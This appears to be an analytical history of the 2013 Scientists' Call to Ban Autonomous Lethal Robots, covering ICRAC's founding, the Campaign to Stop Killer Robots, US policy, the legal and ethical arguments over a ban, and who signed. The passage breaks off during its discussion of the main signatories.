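# The 2013 Scientists' Call to Ban Autonomous Lethal Robots

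## How the Call came about, 2009 to October 2013

The Scientists' Call to Ban Autonomous Lethal Robots is a statement of five short paragraphs against weapons that decide by themselves to use violent force. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an association of academics, released it in mid-October 2013 with 272 signatures from computer scientists, engineers, roboticists and people in neighbouring fields in 37 countries. The signatories wanted a ban on both developing and deploying such weapons. They feared for human responsibility, doubted that robots could obey the law of war, and expected trouble when the robots of different states met. (ICRAC is not the ICRC, the International Committee of the Red Cross, although the initials invite the mistake.)

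When ICRAC was founded in 2009, its founders asked governments to discuss armed robots of every kind, including remote-controlled ones. By the time of the Call four years later, they were asking for a ban on autonomous lethal robots only.

### The terms

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The armed drones of the time did not meet this definition. Asaro (2012) pointed out in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* that a Predator or Reaper could take off, navigate and land automatically, but people still made every decision about targeting and firing. He added that an autonomous weapon need not be a single machine. For example, a computer in one country could take images from a surveillance drone in a second and direct a missile launched from a third.

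*The Need for New Law to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a 2013 memorandum by the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, uses the usual classification of robotic weapons by human control. With a human in the loop, the robot can fire only on a person's command. With a human on the loop, the robot picks targets and fires by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, nobody commands the robot or supervises it. The two organisations also counted an on-the-loop weapon as "fully autonomous" if supervision was so limited that the operator could not override it in practice.

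Distinction, one of two rules of the law of war that recur throughout the debate, requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. In *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines*, Sharkey and Suchman (2013) gave the example of the Harpy, an Israeli munition that loiters in the air until it detects a radar signal. It then compares the signal with a database and attacks if the radar is not friendly. The comparison gives no information about where the radar stands, which could be an air-defence site or the top of a school building.

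Proportionality is the rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, so even an attack on a genuine military target can be unlawful. There is no fixed formula for weighing the harm against the advantage. The US Air Force's legal guide, which Human Rights Watch and IHRC quoted, describes the judgement as "inherently subjective".

The most important forum in 2013 was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. In 1995 they agreed to ban blinding lasers before armies began to deploy them. Campaigners wanted this kind of pre-emptive ban for autonomous lethal robots.

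### Sheffield and Berlin

In September 2009 four academics who had been reading one another's papers met in Sheffield, one of them by electronic link. They were Jürgen Altmann, a physicist and peace researcher at Dortmund; Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology in New York; Noel Sharkey, professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at Sheffield; and Robert Sparrow, an ethicist at Monash University in Australia. By their own account in Altmann, Asaro and colleagues (2013), in *Armed military robots*, robot weapons that choose their own targets had been appearing in the planning documents of all the US forces since the early 2000s, and no governments were discussing the ethical or humanitarian side with one another. The four founded ICRAC and called on the international community to "urgently commence a discussion" about arms control for military robots. ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009)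 lists five points for that discussion:

- the potential of these systems to lower the threshold of armed conflict;
- a prohibition on developing, deploying and using armed autonomous unmanned systems, since "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people";
- limits on the range and weapons of "man in the loop" unmanned systems, and on deploying them in postures that threaten other states;
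- a ban on arming unmanned systems with nuclear weapons;
- a prohibition on developing, deploying and using robot space weapons.

Of the four limits on that list, the Call would keep only the prohibition on autonomous systems.

A year later ICRAC took the subject to a larger group, at a workshop on 20–22 September 2010. The German peace research foundation Bundesstiftung Friedensforschung, which helped pay for the workshop, gives these dates on its web page *Arms Control for Robots*. The organisers planned to invite scholars who had written on the ethics, law or security of unmanned vehicles, along with some people from military research and planning, the Red Cross and a few non-governmental organisations, and politicians or their staff.

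The resulting Berlin Statement, which ICRAC dates to October, is far more detailed than the Call or anything the group had published before. Its supporters wanted an arms control regime that would prohibit armed autonomous robot weapons, nuclear arms on new kinds of autonomous or remote-controlled systems, and robotic space weapons. They wanted only to restrict armed remote-controlled vehicles, by range, payload, endurance and the number each state could field in each class. They also wanted restrictions on very small armed systems.

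Under exceptions listed in a footnote, states might allow automation where it "has long been customary" in weapons and security systems, or where there was a compelling case that people needed it for protection from immediate threats. Guns that shoot down incoming missiles seem to fit either description. But the drafters ruled out in advance the exception that armed forces were most likely to request, which was to let robots decide to use violence so that they could defend themselves and beat their opponents. The drafters thought it would be good if the principle made armed robots less effective, particularly against each other.

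Participants in the workshop on limiting armed robots passed the statement by majority vote, and 21 of them, including all four founders, endorsed it by name. Others disagreed about the wording, the ethics or the political strategy, and some could not vote because of the institutions they worked for. The Call contains no exceptions and does not mention remote-controlled systems, which must have made it much easier to sign.

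### How the Campaign formed

States barely responded when the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions raised the subject in 2010, according to *Scientists from 37 Countries Call for Ban on Autonomous Lethal Targeting*, a legal commentary Just Security published on the day of the Call's release. The momentum came from organisations that had already helped to get weapons banned. Richard Moyes, a veteran of the work against landmines and cluster munitions and later a managing partner of the British group Article 36, approached ICRAC early on. In February 2012 Human Rights Watch, whose arms division had helped to bring about the bans on blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions, also approached ICRAC to discuss how its concerns related to the law of war.

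On 19 October 2012, representatives of these groups met in New York and decided to form a coalition to seek a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2013) later counted seven founding organisations. Altmann and colleagues named six: Human Rights Watch, ICRAC, Article 36, the Dutch peace organisation IKV Pax Christi, the Nobel Women's Initiative and the Pugwash Conferences, an international body of scientists working for disarmament.

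A month after that meeting, on 19 November, Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic published *Losing Humanity: The Case Against Killer Robots*. The 50-page report argued that governments should ban fully autonomous weapons pre-emptively because of the danger to civilians. According to Harvard Law School's summary, the weapons would lack the human qualities that act as a check on killing civilians, and it would be hard to hold anyone accountable for the harm.

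Two days later (ICRAC's founders remembered it as three), on 21 November 2012, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, the first public policy of any country on such weapons. The directive sorts weapons into three groups and sets out what each may do without special approval.

| Kind of weapon | Use without special approval |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous: engages only targets that an operator has selected | Lethal and non-lethal force |
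| Autonomous, with a human supervisor | Local defence of crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, but not selecting people as targets |
| Autonomous, without a supervisor | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some electronic attack, against equipment |

Anything beyond this needed the approval of two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before fielding. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary could waive the conditions for that approval, except the legal review. All the weapons had to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that became notorious for its vagueness. In its *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), Human Rights Watch asked whether one operator in charge of a dozen on-the-loop weapons would be enough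 to meet this requirement.

Opponents of the weapons disagreed about what the directive meant. Human Rights Watch called it "in effect a moratorium", lasting at most ten years and subject to possible waivers, and hoped that the United States would turn it into a permanent ban. Gubrud (2012), writing for ICRAC within a week in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, at first read it as a "stony rejection" of a ban. On a closer reading he saw a rule of thumb, that machines may target machines and people should target people. But he also noticed that the department had provided separate guidelines for lethal systems outside the rule, which suggested to him that approval would not be extraordinary.

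The text supports Gubrud's view, because a moratorium stops an activity for a time and the department had written a procedure for going ahead. He is less convincing when he suggests that the approach seemed calculated to pre-empt the argument of *Losing Humanity*. Two days is not long enough to write a policy with four enclosures, though officials may well have anticipated the argument. The department reissued the directive in January 2023, and Human Rights Watch (2023) judged that the new version was not radically different.

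The coalition went public in London on 23 April 2013 as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, after a day of strategy talks among 60 people from 33 organisations. It called for a comprehensive, pre-emptive ban on the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, through a treaty and national laws. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch coordinated the Campaign. ICRAC had one of the nine seats on the steering committee and provided much of the Campaign's technical commentary. Sharkey was a principal spokesperson, and Altmann and Asaro were two of the Campaign's experts for the press.

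At the end of May, Christof Heyns, by then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, presented a report on "lethal autonomous robotics" to the Human Rights Council. He asked every state to declare a national moratorium on at least the testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use of such robots until there was an international framework for them. He also suggested a high-level panel to study the matter. More than two dozen states spoke about autonomous weapons for the first time.

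Robohub's *Meet the man behind the push to ban killer robots* (2013) relayed a press account that Heyns had drawn heavily on Asaro's research and ICRAC's agenda. Perhaps he did, but he proposed only a moratorium, which leaves open whether the weapons will one day be acceptable, while ICRAC wanted to rule that out.

### When signing opened

It is unclear whether the Call came before or after these events. ICRAC's page for it, *The Scientists' Call* (Sauer 2012), is dated 11 November 2012, eight days before *Losing Humanity*. But the page also has the headline from October 2013, mentions more than 270 signatories and links to the October press release, so someone plainly wrote those parts later. ICRAC's list of posts also gives a second date, 24 June 2018, which is probably when the page was last edited. ICRAC most likely posted the text in November 2012 and built the publicity around it later,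 but the page would look the same if its 2012 date were wrong.

The earliest firm evidence that the Call was open for signing dates from 12 March 2013, when Sharkey (2013), in *A call for engineers to stop autonomous killing machines now*, told ICRAC's readers about an article he had written for the magazine *The Engineer*. He repeated its appeal to "sign our call for a ban" on ICRAC's website. In May, he and Suchman gave the Call's full title in a footnote and described it as "available for signing". Slides from the same month by Waser (2013), who was defending smart machines against some of the Call's reasoning, quote its opening and closing sentences as they appeared in October. ICRAC had therefore been gathering names for at least seven months when it released them, though the exact day signing opened remains unsettled.

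In *Say no to killer robots*, Sharkey also explained that the Call was meant for engineers because "you are the ones who know just how limited machines can be" in judging whom to kill and when. He thought many of them might not realise that their work could end up in an autonomous weapon. The Call also gave individuals a way to take part, while organisations could join the Campaign. Four days after the London launch, Robohub's *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013) directed interested individuals to ICRAC's call.

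### The release

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' press release, *Computing experts from 37 countries call for ban on killer robots* (2013), was under embargo until 11:59 p.m. GMT on 15 October. ICRAC posted its web version on the 16th, so both dates are in use. ICRAC had collected the signatures and was still accepting more, but the release listed press contacts for both groups, Sharkey for ICRAC and Wareham for the Campaign.

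The last page of the release lists events for the coming month. Sharkey and other campaigners would speak at the UN in New York on 21 October and at the UN in Geneva on 13 November. The CCW's annual meeting would follow in Geneva on 14–15 November, and France was expected to propose autonomous weapons as a topic. There was as yet "no international process" on them. Judging by the release, those involved very likely chose the date for these reasons, though none of them seems to have written that down.

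Within the week, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots used the Call in *Start International Talks on Killer Robots* (2013), its press release for the New York event. It described the 272 signatories directly after Sharkey's plea that governments "listen to the experts' warnings". Of the Call's several arguments, the Campaign chose the one that most needed scientists' support, the lack of evidence that robots could identify targets accurately or judge the proportional use of force. For the moral case it relied instead on public opinion, citing a survey of 1,000 Americans in which 68 percent of those with a view opposed the weapons. In the same release, Moyes asked for a legal obligation of "meaningful human control". The details of that standard are still disputed, but its core is that people must understand and influence each use of force well enough to answer for it.

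The Campaign evidently worked from ICRAC's press release rather than the Call itself, since it repeated the release's small misquotation of "in the absence" of evidence as "given the absence". More importantly, it followed ICRAC in describing the target as weapons that decide on the use of force "without any human control". The signatories had objected to weapons "without a human effectively in the decision loop", which also covers a machine whose supervisor has no real chance to intervene.

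Human Rights Watch and IHRC counted at least 30 states that had expressed concern about autonomous weapons by 1 November. Two weeks later, the CCW's members agreed to hold a meeting of experts on these weapons in 2014.

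## What the Call argues, and how well the arguments hold

The Call is about 300 words long, and its signatories gave two kinds of reason for a ban. The first is that in 2013 nobody had shown that a robot could identify targets or weigh civilian harm well enough to obey the law of war, a doubt that better robots could remove. The second is a principle that does not depend on how good the robots are. It appears in the last sentence, which says that decisions about violent force "must not be delegated to machines".

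Doubts about present and near-future machines justify only a moratorium, which Christof Heyns had proposed in May, until someone resolves those doubts. To justify a permanent ban, the signatories needed either the principle or their worries about responsibility and about how robots would interact with each other.

The best objections to a ban were in print before ICRAC released the signatories' names. In February 2013, Michael Schmitt, a professor at the US Naval War College, replied to *Losing Humanity* in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. In April, the law professors Anderson and Waxman argued in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* that states could adapt existing law to the weapons. In July, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* that machines might eventually obey the law better than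 soldiers do. Anderson and Waxman also answered the Call itself the week it was released, in The New Republic's *Don't Ban Armed Robots in the U.S.*

### The demand, applied to three weapons

In the text that Sauer posted for ICRAC, the signatories ask for a ban on developing and deploying weapons in which "the decision to apply violent force is made autonomously". "Violent force" is broader than the title's "lethal", since it includes a robot that fires rubber bullets at a crowd and one that destroys a radar with nobody near it. The text lists no exceptions, although the Berlin Statement had some. A paragraph later, the signatories describe the weapons as robots that can trigger or direct fire "without a human effectively in the decision loop", which does not always cover the same weapons as the first description.

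On a literal reading, the Call bans the Phalanx, a gun that defends warships against missiles. According to the US Navy description that Arkin quotes, it can search, detect, evaluate, track, engage and assess the kill by itself. The crew sets parameters such as the speed and altitude of an incoming missile, and in automatic mode nobody approves the individual burst. The signatories can hardly have wanted to leave sailors defenceless against missiles too fast for human reactions, and Human Rights Watch had left weapons of this kind out of its own analysis. But exempting the Phalanx on the grounds that the officer who switched on automatic mode made the decision would exempt every autonomous weapon, since, as Schmitt points out, somebody has to program each of them.

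That excuse would certainly exempt the Harpy, the radar-hunting munition, which otherwise plainly falls under the ban. Under the Red Cross definition (ICRC 2020), the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike, and this is true of the Harpy. The Call would therefore ban an existing weapon, although the Campaign described its aim as pre-emptive. *False Rubicons*, a law article on the Campaign, objects that armed forces had used weapons with these functions since 1980 and that the Campaign could not specify which of them it meant to ban. The objection applies even more to the Call, which has no definitions.

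Suppose an operator picks out a vehicle, the enemy jams the link, and the drone hits the vehicle anyway. A person made the decision, so a ban on autonomous decisions does not cover this drone. It resembles the fire-and-forget missile, which Schmitt classes as semi-autonomous because the pilot identifies the target. Yet after the link fails, no human is "effectively in the decision loop", and nobody can call off the attack if a bus pulls up beside the vehicle. This matters a great deal when a drone is half an hour from its target, though hardly at all when a missile is seconds away. If the software may also pick a similar vehicle when the original has gone, the drone is autonomous by any definition. An outsider could not tell the two versions apart by looking at them.

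The looser phrase in ICRAC's press release, "without any human control", makes the problem worse. Taken literally, it would ban none of the three weapons, because people set up or launch them all. Such vagueness is forgivable in a petition, but anyone who wanted to turn the Call into a treaty would first have had to decide whether to ban the gun and the drone.

### Responsibility and accountability

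The signatories feared that robots would "undermine human responsibility" for decisions to use force and "obscure accountability" for the results. They did not explain how, but ICRAC's chairman had done so a year earlier. Sharkey (2012) wrote in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* that a robot is not an agent and cannot be held accountable, and that the people involved can all blame one another. The fault might lie with the commander who sent the robot, the programmer of the mission, the manufacturer or the officials who chose to deploy it. Somebody might also claim that the robot was damaged or that the enemy had tampered with it. Sharkey, citing his ICRAC colleague Sparrow, thought it unfair to blame the commander merely for giving the last order.

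Schmitt thinks the worry about accountability rests on a false premise. A person who programs a weapon to commit war crimes is accountable for them, and so is a commander who knew or should have known and did nothing. An operator commits the crime of indiscriminate attack by sending a weapon that cannot tell civilians from combatants into a place where the two mix.

That is convincing for the cases Schmitt describes, but in all of them the culprit knew, or should have known, that something was wrong. A harder case is a weapon that passed its tests, was used in a suitable place and killed a busload of civilians for a reason nobody foresaw. There may be no criminal in that case, though Schmitt could reply that there is none when an ordinary missile loses its guidance either.

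Anderson and Waxman accept the accountability gap. They argue that trying individuals is only one way to enforce the law of war, and that holding the state or armed group as a whole responsible does more to protect people. They think it would be a pity to give up real reductions in harm in order to always have "a human to hold accountable". Sharkey had already answered an earlier version of this argument, saying that many more civilians could die without accountability to enforce the law. Part of the disagreement is factual, since it depends on how much the threat of prosecution restrains soldiers.

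Nobody in this exchange wants to hold the machine responsible. Arkin writes that a human must always bear responsibility in the end, and according to CNAS (2021), an American think tank, the members of the CCW agreed in 2019 that human responsibility "must be retained". States could write that into law without banning anything, for instance by naming in advance an officer who is responsible for whatever the weapon does. This would be hard on the officer, as Sharkey saw, but it would address most of the concern about accountability. That concern is therefore a better argument for a liability rule than for a ban.

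### Biological weapons, chemical weapons and landmines

The signatories cite the bans on these weapons as evidence of a consensus that "not all weapons are acceptable". The bans do show that states can reject a whole class of weapon, but not that robots are such a class. Schmitt accuses Human Rights Watch of blurring the distinction between weapons that are unlawful in themselves and lawful weapons that are used unlawfully. A biological weapon is unlawful even against soldiers, whereas a rifle is lawful but can be used unlawfully, for example to shoot a civilian. He puts autonomous weapons, as a class, in the same category as the rifle. This criticism largely doesn't apply to the Call, because its signatories wrote that the robots were "unacceptable", not that they were already illegal.

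Landmines are the closest precedent, since a mine explodes without anyone having chosen the victim. Anderson and Waxman believe campaigners wrongly concluded from landmines that a weapon is inherently wrong if no person aims it at the moment of firing. They would judge any weapon by whether it can comply with the law, regardless of who or what fires it. A sufficiently good robot might pass that test, although a mine fails it wherever civilians walk.

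They also find the historical precedents for a ban weak. Prohibitions on submarines and military aircraft eroded once the weapons proved useful, and they call the landmine treaty "very much the exception rather than the rule". But they acknowledge that the ban on poison gas has held rather well, and the signatories only needed to show that a ban can work.

A more awkward difference is that autonomy arrives in small steps. Anderson and Waxman imagine a scout robot that points out a threat and leaves the shooting to a soldier. The next version fires unless the soldier vetoes it, and a later one asks permission only when it expects civilian harm above a certain level. They doubt that states could ever agree on the step at which a ban should begin. Yet they also warn that an operator may have too little time or information to make a real decision, which would make a supposedly limited system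 "effectively autonomous". The signatories had used the word "effectively" to cover the same problem. One possible line, then, is the point at which the operator lacks the time or information to refuse for good reasons.

### Speed and lost communications

The signatories saw a trend towards full autonomy because armed forces want faster responses and weapons that keep working when communications fail. Opponents of a ban see the same trend. Anderson and Waxman expect enemies to jam or hack the link between operator and weapon, and one remedy they note is to cut the link and let the robot run on its own programming. Arkin thinks the weapons are inevitable, "perhaps unless outlawed by international law", but doubts that anyone could enforce such a law, citing Pope Innocent II's ban on the crossbow in 1139.

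So one side treats these pressures as a reason to act quickly, while the other treats them as a reason for resignation. Anderson and Waxman add that a ban would do little to constrain the states most inclined to abuse the weapons, and would give those states an advantage. They predict that someone will build and sell a robot for urban combat that shoots at whatever is firing a weapon, without regard for bystanders. Such a robot is much easier to make than a lawful one, and defending against it may require autonomy.

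The signatories did not deal with this objection. A campaigner could reply that the city-fighting robot is a problem for existing law too, since its makers would already be ignoring that law. A treaty would at least give other states a clear rule to cite against the seller, and they would not have to prove how the robot would behave in a particular street.

### Whether machines can obey the law of war

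The signatories saw no "clear scientific evidence" that robots could identify targets, understand a situation and judge proportionality, or that they were likely to do so in the foreseeable future. They put the burden of proof on the builders and did not rule out that robots might manage these tasks in the distant future. Some critics went further and insisted that autonomous weapons will never comply with the law. *Beyond the Ban*, which compares the weapons with human soldiers, calls these scholars "techno-pessimists".

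Sharkey had given three reasons to doubt that a robot could tell civilians from combatants. First, sensors might detect that something was a human being but not much else, and British teenagers could defeat surveillance cameras by wearing hoods. Second, a programmer needs a definition of a civilian, and the law defines one only as a person who is not a combatant. Third, the robot would need common sense. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) gives the example of a fearful civilian and a threatening combatant, whom a soldier tells apart by understanding their intentions.

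Sharkey divided proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is to choose and aim the munition that does the least damage, and the hard one is to decide whether to attack at all. The US military already had software for the easy problem, called bugsplat. In a strike near a school with 200 children, he wrote, such software might reduce the number killed from 200 to 50.

Some opponents of a ban agreed that the technology was far from ready. Anderson and Waxman thought engineers were "a long way off, even in basic conceptualizing", from a machine that could judge proportionality among civilians. Arkin believed that robots could outperform soldiers, "but not soon and not easily". In 2013 the main disagreement was over whether these limits justified a ban.

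Schmitt argues that even a weapon that can't distinguish civilians from combatants can be lawful if its users keep it where there are no civilians, such as around a tank formation in a remote desert or on the high seas far from shipping routes. Iraq's Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War were too inaccurate to be used lawfully against cities, but Iraq could have fired them at troops in the open. Anderson and Waxman suggest a similar shortcut for proportionality, a fixed rule that the weapon doesn't fire if it detects any human within a set distance of the target.

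This is a strong objection, and the signatories partly anticipated it when they wrote that their doubt was "especially true" where battlefields have no clear limits. The legal argument supports a ban in towns far better than one at sea. But Schmitt's solution has a weak point, because it relies entirely on commanders to use a desert weapon only in the desert. By his own account, states check before fielding a weapon whether it is lawful in itself, but generally not how it will be used, and he doubts that these reviews will hold back autonomous weapons as a class.

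Arkin objects that people are a poor standard. Soldiers kill civilians out of fear, revenge and frustration, whereas a robot has no need to protect itself and can hold its fire when the target is uncertain. He and Schmitt both cite the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew, under stress, believed it was descending to attack. Arkin argues that if robots could do better, there might even be a moral duty to use them. He acknowledges that he had only a prototype, tested in simulation. He wanted a moratorium, and did not rule out a ban if international society chose one.

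Sharkey replied that Arkin's software relied on sensing systems that others had yet to develop, and could not itself tell "a granny in a wheelchair and a tank" apart. Asaro wanted researchers to work on improving human decisions instead. The *Vincennes* case supports Asaro at least as well as Arkin, because the ship already had the correct reading and a clearer display might have saved the airliner. The humanitarian case for autonomy requires robots to outperform soldiers who have good machines to help them, which is harder than outperforming frightened soldiers on their own.

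### "The foreseeable future", thirteen years on

The technical doubt has held up least well on identification. In 2012 Sharkey thought that machines might acquire limited visual discrimination, in narrow circumstances, within fifty years. In 2026, software that picks out vehicles in video is common. He also suspected that human-level discrimination, with common sense, might be computationally intractable, though he allowed that some unexpected event could change his mind. That suspicion is much harder to defend now that AI systems can answer open-ended questions about a photograph.

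Still, a machine's ability to recognise a tank is weak evidence that it can recognise a man who is trying to surrender. Clear evidence would come from trials measuring how often a weapon mistakes civilians for fighters in smoke, in bad light and when people are trying to fool it. Armies have obvious reasons to keep such results secret, though Anderson and Waxman urged the United States to resist secrecy as far as it could. Proportionality is even harder to test, because there is no agreed formula for checking the machine's judgments.

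The evidence that such weapons have been used is also uneven. Armed forces have long used weapons that can pick out and attack missiles and rockets on their own, and Schmitt already cited the American Aegis and Patriot systems and Israel's Iron Dome, all under human supervision. Claims of attacks on other kinds of target in current wars are much less firm. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, November 2026) reported that, according to activists, armed drones able to strike independently had been used in a few instances in conflict zones, but not widely. The report names no weapon, place or date. A drone's ability to attack by itself would not prove that it did so on a given day, since it may also work under remote control.

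None of this shows whether such a drone would satisfy the law. An army can field a weapon that fails the test, which is what the signatories feared.

### When algorithms meet

The signatories also predicted that the algorithms of different robots would interact and produce "unstable and unpredictable behavior". Suppose the armed robots of two hostile states patrol close to each other. Whoever shoots first gains an advantage, so both states program their robots to react quickly to signs of attack. A false signal causes one side's robots to fire. The other side's robots correctly identify this as an attack and return fire, and the exchange escalates too quickly for any officer to stop.

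Schmitt dismisses robots that "go rogue" as an invention of Hollywood and compares malfunctions to those of every weapon since the catapult. But the false signal is the only malfunction in this scenario, and the robots respond to it as their programmers intended. Neither state can test for the problem properly without the other's software. Anderson and Waxman accept "unintended and unpredicted interactions" as a real risk. They propose that states develop shared norms and exchange some information. This would help most if governments revealed how their weapons react, which is also what an enemy would most like to know.

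The argument about interacting algorithms is strongest for fights between machines, away from civilians, because algorithms would interact there. The legal argument is weakest for those same fights, which Anderson and Waxman regard as the easiest place to use autonomy lawfully. But the signatories offered no example, and states might reduce the danger by keeping their robots apart or by requiring a person to approve the first shot.

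### The last sentence

The signatories based the prohibition on the "limitations and unknown future risks" of the technology. They added that decisions about violent force must not be delegated to machines, but gave no argument for this. They could have argued that the weapons would destroy human dignity or that every lethal decision needs human judgement, views that Just Security listed on the day of the release.

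Anderson and Waxman find the principle hard to answer because it is one "that one either accepts or does not accept". They hold that what matters morally is how well the shooter behaves, and that whether the shooter is a human or a machine is only the "package". In *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, a post about an earlier declaration of the same kind, ICRAC writes "We declared a new principle" and admits that nobody had claimed to prove the belief from law, philosophy or science.

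Anderson and Waxman also expected that people who accepted driverless cars would come to want the same technology in weapons. Driverless taxis have arrived, but it is not obvious that people have changed their minds about weapons. ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) bases the case for human control on legal compliance and ethics, as the Call does, and in November 2026 ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) carried a warning that states must act now to preserve that control. Scholars still disagree. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, disputed the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller's critique of how opponents of the weapons think about "the human". Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, replied that he doubted they would ever agree.

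The principle would forbid even a robot that killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do. The Call does not mention this consequence, and some signatories may have been unwilling to accept it. If such a robot existed, people who accept the principle would still have a reason to ban its deployment. Everyone else would be left with the worries about accountability and interaction. Those worries would remain even if the machines improved, but they support narrower rules than a ban.

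The ban on development would be the hardest to defend. Testing a robot on a firing range delegates no decision to use force against anyone, so the principle does not forbid it. In their reply to the Call, Anderson and Waxman described banning research before anyone knew what benefits it might bring as "especially pernicious". The signatories did not make the obvious argument that armies tend to use what they have paid to develop.

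## Who signed, and what the signatures show

In October 2013 ICRAC and the Campaign both reported 272 signatures from 37 countries, but both figures are slightly wrong. ICRAC's published list has 272 in its heading but only 270 rows, and two people appear twice, which leaves 268 different names. ICRAC described the list as "revised" on its website, so perhaps somebody removed two rows without updating the heading.

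The two duplicates probably have different causes. An American software engineer appears once without a city and again two rows down with "Maryland", and may have signed again to complete the entry. Tom Ziemke, a Swedish cognitive scientist whom the press release presented as a main signatory, appears eighth from the top and again near the bottom. Both his rows misspell "cognitive" in the same way, which suggests that ICRAC copied the entry to the top and forgot to delete the original.

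The official list of countries omits Pakistan and Finland, which had one signatory each, so the total should have been 39. One other signatory's row gives no country. These errors did little to help the Campaign, since "268 experts from 39 countries" would have been an equally good headline.

The number of countries does make the support look more widely spread than it was. Counting "Scotland" and "England" as the United Kingdom, and American state abbreviations as the United States, the largest groups are:

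| Country | Rows |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 84 |
| United States | 34 |
| Germany | 23 |
| Italy | 19 |
| Netherlands | 18 |
| Sweden | 15 |
| Canada | 14 |

About seven in ten entries on the signatory list are European, and none is African. Twenty of the 39 countries represented have a single signatory, including Iran, Israel and South Korea, while India has two. Nobody signed from Russia or China, two countries that any effective ban would need to include.

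### Professors, fitters and a molecular biologist

The signatories described their own work, using anything from a full professorial title to one word. The next table assigns each entry to one group based on that description. Where someone mentioned several fields, AI and robotics took precedence. Some descriptions could fit more than one group, so the figures are approximate.

| Stated field | Rows | Share |
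|---|---|---|
| AI or robotics | 69 | 26% |
| Other computing | 83 | 31% |
| Other engineering or design | 52 | 19% |
| Another field, or none stated | 66 | 24% |

The first figure is certainly too low, because the well-known AI researchers James Hendler and Bart Selman wrote "computer science", and the roboticist Illah Nourbakhsh gave only his title and university. The press release's headline called the signatories "computing experts", but that fits just over half of them by their own descriptions.

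Many of the rest were working engineers, including a mechanical fitter in the English town of Oswestry and a marine designer in Southampton. Others worked far from the subject, including a molecular biologist, an energy assessor, a human resources worker and a criminology graduate who did public relations for the defence and engineering industries. A few had military connections. One Stockholm programmer gave his field as "military applications", and a British designer of refrigeration systems was also a photographic interpreter in the Royal Auxiliary Air Force. Interpreters identify things in aerial photographs, so he had practical experience of a task that the Call doubted robots could do.

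### How the names came in

The order of the rows probably reflects when people signed, since it is neither alphabetical nor by country, and colleagues often appear next to each other. Seven of the 11 rows from Sheffield, where Noel Sharkey taught, are among the last fifteen on the list, including his own, and six of the eight from Naples are close by. Sharkey must have been one of the first to sign, so the list most likely runs from newest signature to oldest.

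Further up the list, seven people from Lisbon signed within thirteen rows of each other, four from the same research institute. Five people from Toronto signed within six rows, as did the secretary, the chair and a committee member of AISB, a British society for AI research. Elsewhere, seven Britons appear in a row, from civil, mechanical and manufacturing engineering, software and the oil industry. They look very much like readers of *The Engineer*, where Sharkey had appealed for signatures in March.

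Like most petitions, the Call evidently spread by personal contact, through departments and societies, with some help from the press. The 84 British entries, compared with six French ones, therefore mostly reflect where Sharkey worked and wrote. They are not evidence that British engineers disliked the weapons more than French engineers did.

Sharkey is the only one of ICRAC's four founders on the list. Altmann, a physicist, and the philosophers Asaro and Sparrow are not, presumably because the Call begins "As Computer Scientists, Engineers" and they were neither. Some members of the public evidently signed despite that wording.

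### The main signatories and their reasons

In its press release, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots listed Geoffrey Hinton first among the signatories and described him as a founding father of modern machine learning. He was then a professor at Toronto and had spent decades on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI systems. He shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024 and is now by far the most famous person on the list. His prominence was less obvious in 2013. On the day of the release, Just Security highlighted Mark Bishop, Nourbakhsh, Alan Bundy and Hendler as significant signatories, but not Hinton.

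Hendler's signature was perhaps the most useful to ICRAC. He had been chief scientist of an office at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and a member of the US Air Force's science advisory board, so he was hard to dismiss as ignorant of military research or hostile to it. Bruno Siciliano, of Naples, was a past president of the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society. Bundy, an Edinburgh professor who worked on automated reasoning, was a fellow of the Royal Society and a founding fellow of the main American AI association. Selman, a professor at Cornell, was also a fellow of that association. Lucy Suchman, of Lancaster University, had won a lifetime award for research on how people and computers interact, but her endorsement was hardly independent because she had written a paper with Sharkey that year.

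Neither Siciliano nor Selman gave a reason in the release. The other six main names did, and they did not agree on one.

Bundy's reason was technical and legal. He predicted that the weapons "will violate the Geneva Convention" because they could not tell combatants from civilians, and he wanted their use to be as unthinkable as that of chemical weapons. His prediction is considerably stronger than the Call, whose signatories only questioned whether robots could meet the legal requirements. Suchman also mentioned how hard it had become to identify enemy combatants, but she concluded that people should insist all the more on human judgement and accountability.

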